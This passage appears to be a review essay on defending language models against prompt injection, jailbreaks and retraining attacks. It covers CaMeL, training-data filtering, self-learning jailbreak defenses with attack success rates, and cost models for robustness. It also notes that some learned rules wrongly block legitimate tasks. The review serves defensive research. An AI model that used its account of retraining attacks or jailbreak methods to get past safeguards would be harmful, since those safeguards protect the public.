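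CaMeL's designers don't think they have solved prompt injection. In a passage that Willison quotes, they concede that someone has to write and maintain the policies, and that users who see too many approval requests may start to approve everything. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes other, even more restrictive designs that "explicitly prevent" agents "from solving arbitrary tasks". Many people want an assistant that can take on arbitrary tasks, so securing a limited one may look like replacing a harder problem with an easier one.

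The loss in performance does seem to shrink as models improve. On another benchmark, of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that running CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The extension lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for the strongest two. However, they ran these tests with the policies switched off, and Garby and colleagues' rerun suggests that the policies cause most of the loss.

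The decisive experiment would therefore test the strongest models, with the policies on, against attackers who adapt. If the protected agents completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as unprotected ones, and attacks still failed, researchers would have solved most of the original problem indirectly. If designers could restore task completion only by loosening the policies or asking users for more approvals, the critic would be right.

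### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Filtering training data can help against jailbreaks, the attacks CaMeL is weakest against. Even if a jailbreak makes a model willing to answer, it can't extract facts the model never learned.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out biology text that could also be used to cause harm. A fast word search found nothing suspect in more than 90% of the documents. The strictest version of the filter removed all the rest, while a milder version had a trained classifier review some of them. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training. On questions used as a proxy for dangerous biology knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately, and somewhat better than chance when they could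 compare the options. Their other abilities showed no loss.

Anyone who can download a model can also retrain it. Earlier protections, which developers added after the main training, usually failed within a few hundred steps of retraining. The filtered models still resisted retraining after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. Retraining on unrelated text quickly undid Circuit Breakers, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the missing subject.

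This is a modest financial barrier. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two processors, or roughly $100 at $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues agree that computing is cheap and think the real obstacle is finding good text to retrain on. They cite a cost of more than $200,000 for the research collection and tests they used. A group starting from nothing would face a serious expense, but once somebody leaks a suitable collection, everyone else can copy it, much as they can a universal jailbreak.

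Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the researchers included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, so the two defenses covered different weaknesses, but no defense they tested withstood retraining combined with supplied passages. An agent that can search the web could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could read them without the model. That is true, but a capable model might explain the passages to someone who couldn't understand them alone.

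Other teams had found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models less safe. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of its documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. If so, filtering should also work for other bodies of knowledge.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested data filtering on medicine, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was only about one thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models.

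They also tested the worry that a model can't learn to refuse questions about a subject it doesn't know. After the same refusal training, the model trained on data with only medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused other questions no more often. The model trained on data with whole documents removed did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

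Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering and trained a model to get worse at medical text while it was still learning everything else. At one billion parameters, bringing this model up to an unfiltered model's level on medical text took more than 20 times as much retraining text as it did for a model trained with filtering alone. Success was far from certain, since O'Brien and colleagues had added deliberately false biology to the training data and found no clear benefit. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) cautions that missing information does not guarantee tamper resistance, because models that behave identically can differ in how readily they relearn it.

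By Lakatos's standard this work looks progressive, since one team's explanation held up when another team tested it on a different subject. The objection is that developers make the model safer by removing knowledge that doctors and biologists want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that filtering works against some unwanted abilities, but warns of high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality. Filtering out hacking knowledge would be harder still, because defenders need much of it too, and nobody has shown how to remove it while keeping the model good at programming.

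All these experiments used small models, and most tested what the models knew rather than how much they helped with a real task. A better test would compare large models trained with and without the filter, give both web search, and measure how much each helps novices with a harmful task and scientists with a legitimate one. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes part of such a design, in which researchers train models of several sizes with different amounts of filtering and measure how much computing is needed to restore the lost ability. If the filtered model with web search helped novices as much as the unfiltered one, filtering would have solved the problem only for models without internet access.

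### Repairing faster

A developer who expects some attacks to succeed can try to shorten how long they work. Vassilev's advice to keep updating guardrails is consistent with this approach. If attackers find a new jailbreak every 30 days and each repair takes 10 days, the system is vulnerable a third of the time. Cutting the repair time to one day reduces that to about 3%.

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, made this into a research goal for image classifiers. They were pessimistic about robustness because, across a wide range of attack types, the best existing method kept only 3.3% accuracy against the worst one. They proposed aiming for resilience, which they define by four limits on a model's error rate:

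- at most δₖ on kinds of attack it has met before;
- at most δᵤ on a new kind of attack when it first appears, where δᵤ can be larger than δₖ;
- at most δₖ on that new attack once a short time Δt has passed;
- at most δ꜀ on ordinary images throughout.

If δₖ is 10%, δᵤ is 40% and Δt is one day, a classifier that gets 35% of images wrong under a new attack on Monday and 8% on Tuesday would meet the second and third conditions. Whether resilience differs from patching depends mostly on δᵤ. If the designer sets it at 100%, the detective-novel publisher's phrase list qualifies, as long as someone translates it overnight. A lower δᵤ requires each version to make fewer errors on attacks that nobody has tried.

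In 2024, Alwin Peng and colleagues proposed a similar approach for jailbreaks, called "rapid response". A developer takes a few examples of a new jailbreak, has a language model write many variations, and trains a filter on them. The variations are meant to make the filter cover a whole class of attacks instead of a single prompt.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi et al., 2026) automates the repair without changing the model. After each task, a judge reads the full record of what the agent did. If the agent did something harmful, the system writes a rule about what to check next time and merges related rules under broader ones. Before the next task, it adds the most relevant rules to the agent's prompt. The researchers added these parts one at a time and measured how often two adaptive jailbreak methods succeeded against DeepSeek V4 Flash.

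| What the system remembers | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Past successful attacks | 42.3% | 19.7% |
| Rules drawn from those attacks | 28.1% | 14.0% |
| Rules grouped under broader ones | 17.8% | 7.8% |

If each repair stopped only the attack that prompted it, turning attacks into general rules would have gained nothing. Another test, on a different model, separates learning from constant patching even more clearly. Le and colleagues stopped the system from learning after the first 100 harmful requests and let X-Teaming continue. Over the whole run, the attack succeeded on 23.4% of requests with no defense, 13.4% with the frozen rules and 9.4% when the system kept learning. Most of the protection therefore came from rules already in place after those first requests.

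The requests were new but the method of attack was not, so this doesn't show how well the system handles new methods. Le and colleagues accept that it may do worse against attacks very unlike those it has already been exposed to. It can also block legitimate tasks. Some of these involve steps that look harmful in isolation, and when the judge classified one as harmful, the resulting rules blocked similar legitimate tasks. On one set of ordinary tasks, the agent's score fell from 67.3% to 63.1%.

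Whether faster repair is a good substitute for robustness also depends on the harm. A company can refund a fraudulent payment, and learning from the first fraud may prevent many more. But if the first successful jailbreak gives someone usable instructions for a weapon, the repair comes too late. A developer also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. In such cases, settling for quick recovery gives up the most important part of the problem, which is preventing the harm in the first place.

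Researchers could test whether the repairs have taught developers how to resist new attacks by attacking frozen versions of the rules with methods invented afterwards. If later versions resisted these methods no better than earlier ones, developers would only be getting faster at fixing known weaknesses.

### Managing without a robust model

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, doubt that most companies should try to make their models robust at all. They compare the expected cost of an ordinary model's mistakes with that of a robust one's. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy a company gives up for robustness. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on anything else. If all mistakes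 cost the same, the two models break even when

z = A × p

If the standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, z is 0.95 points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. Bunzel found a loss of about eight points for robust CIFAR-10 models, which by this formula is worthwhile only if more than 8% of inputs are attacks. The formula also assumes too much of the robust model, since robust models still err much more often under attack, and it leaves out the extra cost of training.

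But a successful attack can cost far more than an ordinary mistake, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If it costs r times as much, their model gives

z = rAp / (1 − p + rp)

With r = 100 and the same 1% of attacks, a company could give up almost 48 points of accuracy and still break even. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the figure drops back to about 0.9 points. The advice therefore depends on p and r, which a company may barely know. For a chatbot that might help someone cause a disaster, p is tiny and r is enormous, so plausible guesses about them can lead to almost any conclusion.

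Raff and colleagues recommend looking first for protection outside the model. Cryptographic signatures, for example, can help stop an attacker from tampering with training data. A lender could hold back a payment until someone has checked the borrower's identity, which works whether or not the attacker has fooled the model. This applies the thinking behind system design to the whole business.

This shift answers Gilmer's complaint more directly than the other three, because it starts from what attackers do and what they cost. It also explains the least, since a company can follow the advice without learning why models fail. One could fairly call it good management of an unsolved problem. It would become a retreat if researchers took it as a reason to stop working on the cases where Raff and colleagues themselves think robustness is worth pursuing.

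The formula also treats p as fixed, although attackers go where attacks are profitable. If companies left their models easy to fool, the share of attacks might rise enough to change the result of the calculation. Researchers could settle this with records of actual losses, by comparing similar companies that rely on outside controls with those that pay for robust models, and by following both as attacks become cheaper. Raff and colleagues found no ready-made benchmark for studying attacks and remedies across a whole system, so researchers would first have to collect the data.
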